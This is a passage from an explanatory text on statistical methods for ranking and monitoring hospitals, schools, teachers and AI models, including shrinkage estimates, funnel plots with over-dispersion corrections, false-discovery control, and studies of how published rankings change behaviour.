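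Expected ranks also bunch toward the middle when data are scarce. With no data, every unit in a table of 200 would have an expected rank of 100.5. Unrounded expected ranks would show readers how little the data distinguish the units, but Lin and colleagues also provide whole-number ranks by sorting the expected ones.

Choosing between shrunken scores and expected ranks usually makes little difference. If every unit's score is equally precise, raw scores, shrunken scores and expected ranks all give the same order. Lin and colleagues also simulated 200 units whose standard errors varied tenfold and were typically about as large as the real differences between units. Expected ranks missed the true rank by about 46 places (root mean square). Sorting by shrunken scores was less than 1% worse in squared error, while sorting by raw scores was 23% worse. Results for 3,173 US kidney dialysis centres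 were similar. No method gets close to the true order when the data are this noisy.

The purpose of the ranking can matter more. In the opening example, a regulator might want to find models that fail more than 15% of prompts. The chance that a model exceeds that rate is about three in four for B and one in seven for A. If the threshold is 18% instead, the chance is 1.4% for A and 0.1% for B. A is then more worrying, even though its shrunken score is lower, because its failure rate is more uncertain.

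Raw rankings tend to fill both ends of a table with small units, but shrunken scores can favour large ones, because a small unit rarely has enough data to stay far from the average. Gu and Koenker therefore rank units by the probability that their true values lie beyond a chosen cutoff. This reduces that bias but can't supply missing information. In their calculations with bell-curve data and chance errors as large as the real differences, more than half of the units selected as the top 10% did not belong there, even when the selector knew the exact spread of true values.

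Gu and Koenker also applied their methods to 3,230 dialysis centres, using death rates from 2004 to 2006. The official rating system gives its highest grade to 22% of centres, which would be 711. They estimated that 43% of the 711 would not truly be in the best 22%, whether they chose the centres by raw or by shrunken scores. Shrinkage improved the estimates but still left too many mistakes in a list of 711. When they limited the expected share of mistakes to 20%, their method selected only 230 centres.

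Shrunken scores also shouldn't be used to count how many models cross a danger line, because they vary less than the true failure rates. With a weight of 0.36, true failure rates with a standard deviation of 3 points produce shrunken scores with a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. Among 1,000 models with an average failure rate of 10%, about 23 would truly fail more than 16% of prompts, but fewer than one would have a shrunken score that high. More generally, no single set of estimates can be best for individual scores, ranks and the overall spread at once, as Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) state in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*.

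### When small hospitals really are worse

Shrinking a unit's score toward the average assumes the average is a good first guess for that unit. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, made this assumption on Hospital Compare, a website that reported the share of each hospital's heart attack patients who died within 30 days. The national figure was about 15%. The site's statistical method moved each hospital's rate toward the national average, so a hospital with few patients came out near average almost regardless of its record.

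George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, asked whether these near-average results were "a discovery or an assumption" and concluded that they were a mistake. A single small hospital has too few patients to check its estimate, but small hospitals as a group have plenty. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, had already checked the estimates for small hospitals as a group, using data on 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. The method significantly underestimated deaths at small hospitals, and adding each hospital's number of patients to the model improved its predictions.

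In *Hospital volume and 30 day mortality*, Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) found that hospitals with more patients had lower death rates for heart failure and pneumonia, as well as heart attacks, after adjusting for patients' risks.

The remedy is to shrink toward the average for similar hospitals:

shrunken rate = average for hospitals of this size + w × (rate − average for hospitals of this size)

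George and colleagues fitted several versions to two years of Medicare data and tested them on the following six months. They checked whether each version's predictions, added up over many hospitals, matched the new data for different kinds of hospitals. Their revised versions used each hospital's patient numbers, nursing staff, trainee doctors and ability to perform heart procedures.

Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, tested the remedy on 115,084 patients who had an aortic valve replaced at 1,166 hospitals. They divided each group's actual deaths by the number expected from its patients' condition, so a ratio of 1 means average performance.

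| Cases at the hospital | Actual deaths / expected deaths | Median estimate, standard shrinkage | Star ratings that differed between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 | 29.1% |
| 25–49 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 8.5% |
| 50–124 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 10.4% |

Standard shrinkage made hospitals with almost twice the expected deaths look average. Shrinking each hospital's score toward a mean predicted from its volume brought the typical estimate close to the actual ratio of observed to expected deaths in every size group. Of the 93 smallest hospitals that had received three stars out of five, 56 dropped to one or two.

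Glance and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the standard method does not distort star ratings for hospitals with more than 25 cases, the minimum for public reporting. That is fair for the star ratings, most of which stayed the same, but not for the estimated death rates. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had 37% more deaths than expected, yet their typical estimate was 2% fewer than expected.

There are also good arguments against using volume. Suppose that the national death rate is 15%, that small hospitals average 19%, and that one small hospital loses 2 of 20 patients, or 10%. With a standard error of 8 points and a between-hospital standard deviation of 2, the hospital's own rate gets a weight of about 0.06. Shrinking that rate toward the national average gives 14.7%, while shrinking it toward the small-hospital average gives 18.5%. The second figure is probably the better prediction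 for a patient, but it rests almost entirely on what happened at other hospitals. A hospital could also improve its published rate by treating more patients, even if its care got no better.

The link between volume and deaths may also be weaker than it looks. In 1996 Goldstein and Spiegelhalter cited research suggesting that earlier studies of heart surgery had exaggerated it. And volume is only one of many characteristics that could predict a hospital's results. Each characteristic statisticians add changes which hospitals count as similar, and no formula determines when to stop adding them.

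Statisticians can correct the bias by using volume to predict a hospital's deaths, but they should not also use it to set the expected number of deaths that the hospital is judged against. If they do, a small hospital will look acceptable as long as it does no worse than other small hospitals, and the comparison will leave out the extra deaths associated with low volume. Silber and colleagues warned that reports based on hospital characteristics need care.

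Volume-based shrinkage is better for a patient who wants the best available prediction. A regulator deciding whether to penalise a hospital has to rely on that hospital's own record, and a record of 20 patients is too small for that.

### Shrinkage in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have begun to use multilevel models too, including the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES and the mixed models that NIST recommends. These models are most useful when each group of results covers only a few tasks. Suppose an AI agent attempts ten tasks in each of six areas of computer security. It passes half of the tasks overall but nine out of ten in one area. If its true pass rates in the six areas have a standard deviation of 10 points, its score in an area, with a standard error of about 16 points, gets a weight of 0.29, and its overall average gets the rest. A tester should then expect the agent to pass about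 61% of new tasks in the area where it passed 90%.

That example shrinks one model's results in different areas toward their average, so no developer's score moves toward a competitor's. Shrinking different models' scores toward one another is more contentious, and on an ordinary benchmark it often achieves little. All the models attempt the same tasks, so their standard errors are similar and shrinkage hardly changes their order. It does lower the top score, which offsets some of the winner's curse, but only a small part in Xu and colleagues' simulations.

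An invented leaderboard helps explain why. Suppose the scores average 55% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the leader has 79% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The real differences between models are so much larger than the chance error that the leader's own score gets a weight of almost 0.99, and shrinkage lowers it by only 0.3 points. Now suppose the group includes only the strongest recent models, with an average of 77% and a between-model standard deviation of 1 point. The weight falls to 0.24, and shrinkage lowers the leader's score by 1.5 points. The correction is about five times as large only because the comparison group changed.

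Shrinkage matters more on leaderboards based on votes, where some models have much more data than others. By the earlier rough calculation, an Arena rating has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 2 points after 43,000. If the leading models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, a newcomer with 1,000 votes and a rating 30 points above their average has its rating shrunk to about 20 points above it. The rating of an established model with 43,000 votes, 25 points above the average, barely changes, so that model now ranks above the newcomer.

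### Which models form one group

Statisticians call units exchangeable if, before seeing any results, they have no reason to expect one to do better than another. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter assumed by default that institutions were exchangeable after adjusting for intake. Goldstein still treats this as the standard starting point for schools within one system. The assumption fits AI models less well, because a model at its highest effort setting should beat the same model at its lowest, and a new model should usually beat one from two years ago.

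If one developer has 20 versions of a model on a list and another has two, the first developer's models will dominate the group average. A multilevel statistical model can deal with this by moving each version toward the average of its family and each family toward the overall average. This works well for small updates but badly if the developer has changed how it trains the model, because earlier versions' scores may then be a poor guide to the new one.

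When models improve quickly, shrinking a new model's score toward the mean of every model on a list can hide real improvement. Analysts can instead shrink it toward a mean predicted from the release date, just as hospital statisticians predict the mean from volume. Suppose the models on a list fail 10% of safety prompts on average, but the trend for new releases has fallen to 6%. A new model fails 14% of a short test, and its own result gets a weight of 0.25. Shrinkage toward the trend gives it an estimated failure rate of 8%, which is better than the list average even though its own result was worse. That estimate depends mostly on other models' results, and George and colleagues' question about small hospitals applies here too.

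Analysts should group models by facts known before the test, such as release date, size and developer. If they grouped models by score, the same luck would affect both a model's score and the average it is pulled toward. They should also publish each raw score and its standard error next to the shrunken score, so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from the group.

AI testers can run more prompts to reduce the error, whereas hospital statisticians can't get more patients on request. For a model that fails about 10% of prompts, a test of 900 prompts has a standard error of 1 point. In the opening example, that would raise the weight to 0.9, so the choice of group would have little effect on the result. Where testers can afford more tests, running them is better than debating which models belong together. Shrinkage is most valuable for evaluations that are too expensive to repeat,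 such as long agent tasks or tests that need expert judges.

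## Funnel plots: judging against a standard instead of ranking

A regulator who wants to know which AI models give too many harmful answers can compare each model with a standard, without ranking them, and ask whether chance could explain the gap. A funnel plot shows this comparison. Each model is a dot, with its score on the vertical axis and its sample size on the horizontal axis. A flat line marks the standard. Curved lines above and below it, called control limits, show how far the score of a model that exactly meets the standard could plausibly stray by chance. The limits get closer together as the sample size grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

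The limits go back to Walter Shewhart's control charts of the 1930s, according to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*. David Spiegelhalter adapted them for comparing institutions, and his 2005 paper became the standard reference. British hospitals now use funnel plots for children's heart surgery, joint replacements and kidney transplants, among other things.

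### Drawing the limits

Suppose the measure is the share of a model's answers that are harmful, the standard is 5%, and the sample size is the number of test prompts. For a model whose true rate is exactly the standard, t,

standard error = √( t(1 − t) / n )

inner limits = t ± 1.96 × standard error

outer limits = t ± 3.09 × standard error

Such a model has about a 5% chance of landing outside the inner limits and a 0.2% chance of landing outside the outer ones, so statisticians call them the 95% and 99.8% limits.

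| Prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 0% to 11.7% |
| 400 | 1.1 | 2.9% to 7.1% | 1.6% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 4.3% to 5.7% |

A model with 9 harmful answers in 100 is inside the inner limits, so its result is unremarkable, while a model with 80 in 1,000 is outside the outer limits. A league table would put the first model below the second, although the evidence against the second is much stronger.

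The standard error is calculated from the standard, not from the model's own score, which can change the result near the limits. A model with 64 harmful answers in 1,000 falls just outside the upper 95% limit, but an ordinary confidence interval around its score, from 4.9% to 7.9%, includes 5%. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, recommend using the limit to decide whether a unit meets a standard. They also point out that once the standard is fixed, an analyst can draw the limits before seeing any results.

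The formulas are rough approximations when there are few harmful answers. With 100 prompts, they put the upper outer limit at 11.7%, but a model that exactly meets the standard has a 0.4% chance of giving 12 or more harmful answers, four times the intended 0.1%. An exact calculation raises the limit to about 13%.

Choosing the standard takes more care than drawing the lines. In 2004 the British government told hospital trusts to halve their cases of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, and based each trust's targets on its count in a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in 2002–03 but only 23 in the baseline year that followed. In the next three years it had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target each time. Much of the apparent worsening was probably regression to the mean after one lucky year. A developer whose safety target is based on one unusually good test would have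 the same problem.

### When too many units fall outside

Hospital mortality is usually measured as the ratio of actual to expected deaths. The standard is 1, and the ratio's standard error is about 1 / √(expected deaths). English trusts now average about 2,400 deaths a year on the main national measure, so the 95% limits for a typical trust would be 0.96 and 1.04. Trusts differ by more than that for many reasons, so a large share would fall outside the limits.

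This is over-dispersion, which means that units vary more than sampling error alone would explain. Spiegelhalter and colleagues list four causes. Very large samples can make trivial differences statistically significant. Some measures depend more on a trust's policies than on chance. Adjustment for patients' condition may be poor, or some trusts may really give worse care.

There are two common corrections, and both widen the limits. The multiplicative one assumes that the formula understates the chance error in every unit's score by the same factor. For each unit, let z be its distance from the standard in standard errors. Then

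φ = average of z²

limits = t ± 1.96 × standard error × √φ

If every unit met the standard and results varied only by chance, φ would be about 1. If φ is 4, the limits are twice as wide. This correction makes sense when events come in clusters. In the published discussion of the 2012 paper, Woody Caan, a former health service manager, gave the example of violent incidents on a ward, which often followed one another in a single "nightmare shift", so ten incidents were not ten independent pieces of evidence.

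The additive correction assumes that units have different true values, with a standard deviation of τ around the standard:

limits = t ± 1.96 × √(standard error² + τ²)

If all the units have the same standard error, τ² is roughly the observed variance minus the chance variance, as in the calculation for shrinkage. Unlike ordinary limits, limits that include τ² never narrow to zero width, because a larger sample doesn't reduce τ.

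The two corrections can flag different units as unusual. The table below uses the 5% standard again, with an assumed φ of 4 for one correction and an assumed τ of 1 point for the other.

| Prompts | 95% limits, uncorrected | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 0% to 13.5% | 0.3% to 9.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 4.1% to 5.9% | 3.0% to 7.0% |

A score of 11% on 100 prompts is outside the additive limits but inside the multiplicative ones. The reverse is true of a score of 6.5% on 10,000 prompts.

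When analysts applied both corrections to real NHS figures on heart bypass survival, emergency readmissions and teenage pregnancies, the band a trust received again depended on the correction. The Healthcare Commission, the regulator at the time, adopted the additive version for its star ratings. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also generally recommend it, because the spread of scores among large trusts usually stops narrowing.

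Their best-known example is Mid Staffordshire, a trust where an investigation that began in 2008 found sustained excess deaths and serious organisational failures. The trust's figures for emergency patients in the third quarter of 2006 were above the upper 99.8% limit with the additive correction. The multiplicative correction doubled the width of the limits and put the trust inside them. This shows how much can depend on the choice of correction, though one case chosen in hindsight doesn't prove that the additive correction is better.

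Before either calculation, analysts usually limit the influence of extreme units, which would otherwise widen the limits used to detect them. One method, Winsorising, replaces z values below the 10th percentile or above the 90th with the values at those percentiles. England's hospital mortality measure drops the extreme values instead, according to CRAN's software guide *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*. In the guide's example of patients' length of stay at 54 Arizona hospitals, 25 hospitals were outside the uncorrected 99% limits and 9 were outside the corrected ones.

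Wider limits mean fewer false alarms, but they also treat existing differences between units as normal. The *Significance* article *Stafford Hospital* compares two funnel plots of the same English hospital data, published in 2012. Thirty-four trusts had more deaths than the uncorrected limits allowed, but only 10 exceeded the wider, corrected limits. The article acknowledges that investigating 34 trusts would have had little credibility within the NHS, but argues that the NHS, by using the wider limits, implicitly accepts that similar patients face different risks in different places.

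*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* calls statistical correction a last resort. If too many units fall outside the limits, analysts should first look for a factor that the adjustment left out. That is good advice when such a factor can be found, but otherwise some correction is still necessary. Publishing the limits with and without the correction would let readers see how much variation it accounts for.

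### How England monitors hospital deaths

England's main measure is the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, which counts deaths in hospital and within 30 days of discharge. In January 2012 its publishers moved to a single set of bands based on 95% limits with the additive correction (Health and Social Care Information Centre, *SHMI specification*, 2015). They class each trust's deaths as "higher than expected", "as expected" or "lower than expected".

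NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 118 trusts, 9.3 million discharges and about 282,000 deaths in the year to March 2026. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected, 8 had fewer, and the other 99 were within the limits. Chance alone would put about three trusts above the limits and three below. Five of the 11 high trusts had also been high a year earlier, and 7 of the 8 low trusts had also been low. Chance would rarely produce this much overlap, so some of the differences must be lasting. They may still come from how hospitals record illnesses, or from differences between patients that the adjustment misses.

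NHS England therefore describes a high figure as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, and warns that a figure within the limits does not prove good care. It publishes the control limits in *SHMI statistical model data* (2026), so outsiders can redraw the chart.

NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* also states that it is "inappropriate to rank trusts" by this measure. Each ratio compares a trust's results with those an average hospital would have had with the same patients. Two trusts that treat very different patients can therefore have the same ratio even if one would be better for a particular patient. NHS England still ranks trusts every three months in its general league table.

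### Testing many units at once

With 95% limits, about one in 20 units that meet the standard will fall outside by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the yearly change in MRSA rates at 168 trusts and found 16 outside these limits. About 8 would be expected by chance, so perhaps half of the 16 were false alarms. Three trusts were outside the 99.8% limits, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues make a similar estimate for HealthGrades, an American company that gave one or five stars to hospitals outside 90% limits. Between 10% and 15% of hospitals got each of these ratings, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so a third to a half of the ratings were probably false.

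Holm's correction, described earlier for rank intervals, limits the chance of even one false result. That is too strict for someone who expects to find several real problems and can tolerate a few mistakes. They can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the units flagged.

Suppose an analyst tests 50 models and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The usual procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 10% / 50, or 0.2%, the second with 0.4%, the third with 0.6%, and so on. It then finds the last p-value below its threshold and singles out that model and all those before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.01%, 0.3% and 0.5% and the rest are above 10%, the analyst singles out three models. Holm's correction at 5% would single out only the first.

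These thresholds change with the data, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues found hard to justify to the public. In their experience, keeping false alarms below 10% usually led to a threshold near 0.1%, so the regulator fixed it at 0.1%, which corresponds to the upper 99.8% limit of a funnel plot.

The regulator needed a strict threshold because it was watching about 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 trusts, or nearly 200,000 series of results. It used running totals of excess deaths instead of separate funnel plots, and grouped conditions with few patients. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Between August 2007 and July 2008, staff received 85 alerts, including some from a separate system at Imperial College, and raised 42 with the trusts after ruling out causes such as faulty records. In 2009–10, about 30% of alerts led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan.

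Strict thresholds also miss more real problems. In the discussion of the paper, Ian Hunt asked whether the system could find moderate or slowly developing problems as well as extreme ones like Mid Staffordshire. We can't tell from the alert figures, because they include only the problems the system found.

### What it means to be inside the limits

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter had raised a different objection to judging schools by whether their intervals include the average: "the mean has no special status", and two schools can both be consistent with the average yet differ from each other. Similarly, two models can both fall inside a funnel plot's limits and still differ. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 3.9% of 1,000 prompts, and another to 6.1% of a separate 1,000. Both are inside the 95% limits around a standard of 5%, but the difference between them is statistically significant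 when tested directly. A buyer choosing between them should use the direct test.

The objection is strongest when the standard is the group's average. If every model became more harmful at the same pace, the average would rise with them and no model would stand out. A standard based on how much harm is acceptable doesn't have this weakness, although someone has to choose and defend it.

A more serious problem is that a small sample can hide very poor performance. In June 2013 the NHS in England began to publish death rates for individual surgeons. Kate Walker and colleagues calculated how many operations it would take to identify a poor performer, and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) summarises the results. The typical bowel cancer surgeon does about 10 operations a year, and it would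 take ten times that number to have even a 60% chance of detecting a real problem (the statistical power). With three years of data, about three-quarters of heart and hip-fracture surgeons had done enough operations, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons and 9% of those who operate on the stomach and gullet had.

In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) examined the published figures for six types of operation. The typical bowel surgeon had done 55 operations in three years, and 3% of patients died within 90 days. The team estimated that a surgeon with triple that death rate would have only about a 20% chance of falling outside the 95% limits.

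That estimate looks too pessimistic for 95% limits. A direct binomial calculation puts five deaths in 55 operations just outside the upper limit, and a surgeon with a true death rate of 9% would have at least five deaths about 56% of the time. Crossing the 99.8% limit takes about seven deaths, which lowers the chance to 22%. Even with 95% limits, the chart would miss almost half of the surgeons with three times the normal death rate.

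The published tables listed about 3,300 surgeons across the six operations and rated all but one as acceptable. With so little statistical power, those ratings are almost no evidence that the other surgeons were safe. Both groups of researchers recommend reporting rare outcomes by hospital, where the numbers are larger, and using more common outcomes for individual surgeons.

Larger units can have this problem too. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units from 2013 to 2023, found signs of systematic differences even among units inside the limits, partly because the limits had been widened for over-dispersion.

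Every chart of AI models could include the chance of flagging a model that misses the standard, which is simple to calculate. Suppose the standard is 5% harmful answers and a model gives them 10% of the time. On 100 prompts, the model has a 55% chance of exceeding the upper 95% limit and about a 20% chance of exceeding the exact 99.8% limit. On 1,000 prompts, it will almost certainly exceed both. Finding no model outside the limits is therefore informative with 1,000 prompts but nearly worthless with 100.

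### Which AI data suit a funnel

A funnel plot adds little on an ordinary benchmark. Every model attempts the same tasks, so all the dots have the same sample size and the funnel becomes a flat band. A bar chart with two horizontal lines would show the same thing.

The usual limits may also be wrong for such data. If the standard is the average of the models tested, much of the luck in which tasks were chosen cancels out, because it affects all the models. With the correlation of 0.64 from the earlier 500-task example, the limits should be about 60% as wide. If the standard is external, that luck doesn't cancel out, and an unusually hard set of prompts could push many models outside the limits together.

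Funnel plots are more useful when sample sizes differ widely, as they do for incidents during real use. Suppose the standard is 5 reported incidents per million conversations. Model A has 16 incidents in 2 million conversations, against an expected 10. Model B has 1,120 in 200 million, against an expected 1,000. A's rate is 8 per million and B's is 5.6, so a ranking would make A look worse. But A's ratio of observed to expected incidents is 1.6, just inside its upper 95% limit of 1.62, while B's ratio is 1.12, above its upper 99.8% limit of 1.10.

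B's excess is probably real, but it may not be important, and B may not be the cause. A model used for medical questions will produce different incidents from one used for programming, and some companies make reporting easier than others. An analyst would have to adjust the expected number for these differences, as hospital statisticians do for patients' illnesses, and AI companies would have to release the usage figures this requires.

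Red-team tests, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, also vary in size. Here the main difficulty is clustering, because a tester who finds a weakness will often exploit it again and again. If each tester makes 20 attempts and the results of any two attempts by the same tester have a correlation of 0.1, then

φ = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

and the limits should be about 1.7 times as wide as the simple formula gives. Counting testers or distinct weaknesses instead of attempts would avoid much of the problem.

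A funnel plot can also compare one model's results across groups of prompts. A developer might test a chatbot with 5,000 prompts in English and 80 in Welsh, and use the chatbot's overall failure rate as the standard. The plot's limits allow for sample size. In a list ranked by failure rate alone, languages with few prompts would fill both ends, as small schools do.

Funnel plots suit votes if every model is compared with the same opponent. Suppose a company wants to know whether visitors prefer its new models to the one it already sells. The standard is then a 50% win rate, with 95% limits of about 45% and 55% after 400 votes, and 49% and 51% after 10,000. The average rating of a whole leaderboard would be a less helpful standard, because old and new models differ so much in quality that most would fall outside the ordinary limits. A correction for over-dispersion would treat those differences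 as normal variation.

Whatever the data, testers can check whether they have singled out the right units. The Healthcare Commission inspected the trusts its statistics marked as most at risk and a random selection of the others. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that in 2006 the inspectors overturned 26% of the high-risk trusts' claims to meet a standard, compared with 13% in the random group. The statistics were better than chance at finding problems, but the random inspections showed that they also missed many. An AI regulator could likewise retest every model outside the limits and a few chosen at random from inside them.

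## What published rankings have done to hospitals, schools and colleges

A statistical flaw in a ranking matters most when somebody acts on it. Researchers have studied how patients, students, house buyers, surgeons and schools respond to published comparisons, and have found three harms. Readers react to a rank or grade more strongly than the data justify. Governments and newspapers publish ratings of named people that are largely due to chance. And people who are scored sometimes protect their scores at the expense of those they serve, which is usually called gaming. Clearer uncertainty intervals could reduce the overreaction and the noisy ratings, but would do much less to reduce gaming, which can follow the publication of any score. Publication has also improved some services, and the evidence for that deserves the same scrutiny.

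### Following the rank instead of the score

The American magazine US News & World Report ranks hospitals by specialty. For each of the 40 to 50 hospitals on a list, it has printed a rank and a quality score in percent. The scores show the order of the hospitals and the size of the gaps between them, so a reader who has the scores doesn't need the ranks. In *Reacting to Rankings*, Pope (2008) tested whether patients used the ranks anyway.

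Pope counted patients on Medicare, whose insurance gives them a wide choice of hospitals, and compared each hospital's department with itself over several years. In outline, his calculation was

log(patients) = department's usual level + effect of the year + β × last autumn's rank + curve in the quality score

If patients used only the score, a department's rank would have no effect on its patient numbers after controlling for the score. Without that control, Pope estimated that each place a department gained brought 0.88% more non-emergency patients. Adding the control made the estimate less precise but hardly changed its size. Departments moved an average of 5.5 places a year, enough to change their patient numbers by about 5%.

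In one example, Pope compares two University of California hospitals. In 1998 the San Francisco hospital fell from 6th to 8th for digestive disorders, which put it behind the Los Angeles hospital in 7th. Between 2002 and 2003 the gap between their scores changed by as much as it had in 1998, but their ranks stayed the same. Patients who cared only about the score would respond equally to both changes. Pope's results imply that patients respond more when the order changes.

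Two findings suggest that patients were responding to the rankings rather than to real improvements in the departments. Emergency patients, who seldom choose their hospital, showed no significant response to rank. Patient numbers also showed no clear response to the following year's rank before it was published, even though the data behind it were one to three years old by publication.

People who followed the hospital rankings were also largely following reputation. US News said it based a third of each hospital's score on a survey of doctors, a third on death rates and a third on other hospital characteristics. But survey results varied far more between hospitals than death rates did, so in 2000 the survey alone accounted for over 95% of the variation in scores, and death rates alone for less than 1%.

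Nearly half of Pope's data came from California, and he couldn't tell whether patients or their doctors were reading the rankings. He also didn't measure whether the patients who switched hospitals did any worse. If two hospitals are nearly equal, a patient loses little by picking the worse one, but a hospital that drops a few places still loses patients and income.

*Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) found a similar response to the magazine's college rankings. A college that rose one place received about 1% more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, the ranking information had no effect on applications, even though readers still had data on quality and an explanation of the method. An alphabetical list therefore prevents overreaction to small gaps, but it may also lead readers to ignore large ones.

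Letter grades can have the same effect as ranks. Florida began grading its schools from A to F in 1999. In *What's in a Grade?*, Figlio and Lucas (2001) compared sale prices of the same houses in Gainesville before and after the grades came out, allowing for schools' test scores and for price trends in each small neighbourhood. An A instead of a B for the local elementary school added more than $9,000 to the price of a house, in school zones where many houses sold for between $100,000 and $150,000.

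The schools themselves differed much less than the grades suggested. Finley Elementary met every condition for an A but one. The share of its pupils who passed the writing test had fallen by six percentage points in a year, and the state allowed a fall of no more than five. For a school that tests 100 pupils a year and passes about 80% of them, the standard error of a year-to-year change is

√( 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 ) ≈ 0.057

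or 5.7 points, so a fall of six points could easily be chance. Figlio and Lucas also show that equally reasonable rules would have reversed some of the grades.

Their comparison of A and B schools covered only six schools, so some other change near the two A schools in 1999 could explain part of the price difference. The published version, *What's in a Grade?* (2004), used home sales from the state of Florida and again found that grades affected prices beyond the effect of test scores. The effect shrank over time, which the paper attributes to a large random component in the grades. Buyers apparently gave the grades less weight after seeing them go up and down.

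In England, home buyers paid more to live near schools whose exam results had been raised by luck. Examiners could review papers that had narrowly missed a target and raise them to a pass. Some examiners were more lenient than others, and which schools got them was random. According to the University of Maryland's *Home Prices Rose, Gentrification Surged Near Schools With Inflated Test Scores*, house prices rose by an average of £5,827 near the schools whose pupils received the most upgrades. In fast-growing areas where parents could choose between several schools, the increase was £8,292.

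An ordinary confidence interval would have understated this error, because one generous examiner can raise many results at the same school.

Published results can still help parents choose a school. *Raising attainment in schools*, a case study for the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's assessment of university research, reports that some school measures led to substantially better choices than picking at random, while others helped much less. This is compatible with Leckie and Goldstein's finding that the data can separate only a handful of schools, because the school with the higher estimate is still more likely to be the better one, even when both estimates are uncertain.

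### Teachers named in the newspapers

On 24 February 2012, New York City released performance ratings of about 18,000 named teachers, after their union lost a long legal battle to prevent it. The city scored each teacher with a "value-added" method, which adjusts for pupils' earlier results and backgrounds, much as statisticians do when they compare schools. It converted the results to percentile ranks and labelled the bottom 5% "low", the next 20% "below average", the middle half "average", the next 20% "above average" and the top 5% "high".

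The margins of error were wide, and reporters had trouble describing them. WNYC's *City Teacher Data Reports Are Released* (2012) said that a maths score could on average be 35 points off and an English score 53. Those figures were the full widths of the intervals, so the error in either direction was about half as large. DNAinfo's *Find Your NYC Teachers Test Report Score* (2012) explained that a maths teacher at the 50th percentile might have been anywhere from the 32nd to the 68th.

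In the Shanker Institute's *Reign Of Error*, Matthew Di Carlo checked the city's labels against each teacher's interval. The institute has ties to a national teachers' union, but he used the city's data.

| Subject and data | Average width of interval (percentile points) | Teachers not clearly different from average | Labels that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, one year | 46 | Almost two-thirds | About 13% |
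| Maths, several years | 30 | About half | About 8% |
| English, one year | 62 | 82% | Almost 30% |
| English, several years | 48 | 70% | About 20% |

The multi-year interval widths are for teachers with five years of data, and the other figures in those rows are for teachers with two to five years. Di Carlo counted a label as wrong if the city called a teacher above or below average but the interval included the midpoint, or if the city called a teacher average but the interval didn't include it. The wrong labels made some teachers look better than the evidence justified and others look worse. His check is lenient because it ignores differences between "low" and "below average" and doesn't adjust for testing thousands of teachers at once.

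Sean Corcoran, a researcher at New York University, had calculated even wider intervals, including one of 61 points for one year of maths scores. In DNAinfo's *Controversial Teacher Evaluation Data Riddled With Problems Experts Warn* (2012), he said the data couldn't distinguish a teacher at the 50th percentile from one at the 75th.

The teacher with the highest rating for 2009–10 had only one year of data, from 32 pupils. But the ratings did contain some information. WNYC reported that 521 teachers had been in the bottom 5% in at least two years and 696 in the top 5%, probably more than chance alone would produce.

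Some mistakes came from errors in teaching records, not from sampling. The city gave teachers a website to check which classes their ratings were based on, and about 37% of them used it. Of those, 3% found classes they had never taught. One teacher had a rating for a term she had spent on maternity leave.

News organisations handled the data differently. The New York Times printed each teacher's interval without the label, while the Wall Street Journal printed both. According to Chalkbeat's *City releases teacher data reports and a slew of caveats*, at least three outlets declined to publish the names, including GothamSchools, which cited doubts about the data's reliability. Two years earlier the Los Angeles Times had published similar ratings, but only for teachers with at least 60 pupils. Di Carlo calculated that the same rule in New York would have removed almost 30% of the multi-year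 ratings and nearly all of the single-year ones.

These reports show that many of the labels were unreliable, but they don't show how publication affected teachers' careers or their pupils. The most concrete consequence came from the city's private use of the scores the year before the release, when it flagged 133 teachers with low scores who were due for tenure, or permanent job protection. More than a third received tenure anyway, after their superiors gave other factors more weight.

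Publishing a label for each teacher was still a clear case of false precision. The city could have reduced it by labelling only the teachers whose intervals excluded the average, or by requiring a minimum number of pupils.

Houston's school district did take the standard error into account, and still ended up in court. It used a value-added system from the software company SAS and rated teachers by

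index = score / standard error

A teacher with an index of at least −2 but less than −1 was rated "below" average, and one with an index under −2 was rated "well below". If 1,000 teachers were all exactly average, about 160 would score under −1 by chance, and about 23 of those would score under −2. The index measures how strong the evidence is that a teacher differs from average, rather than how large the difference is. Two teachers who both score 3 points below expectation get indices of −1.5 and −3 if their standard errors are 2 and 1.

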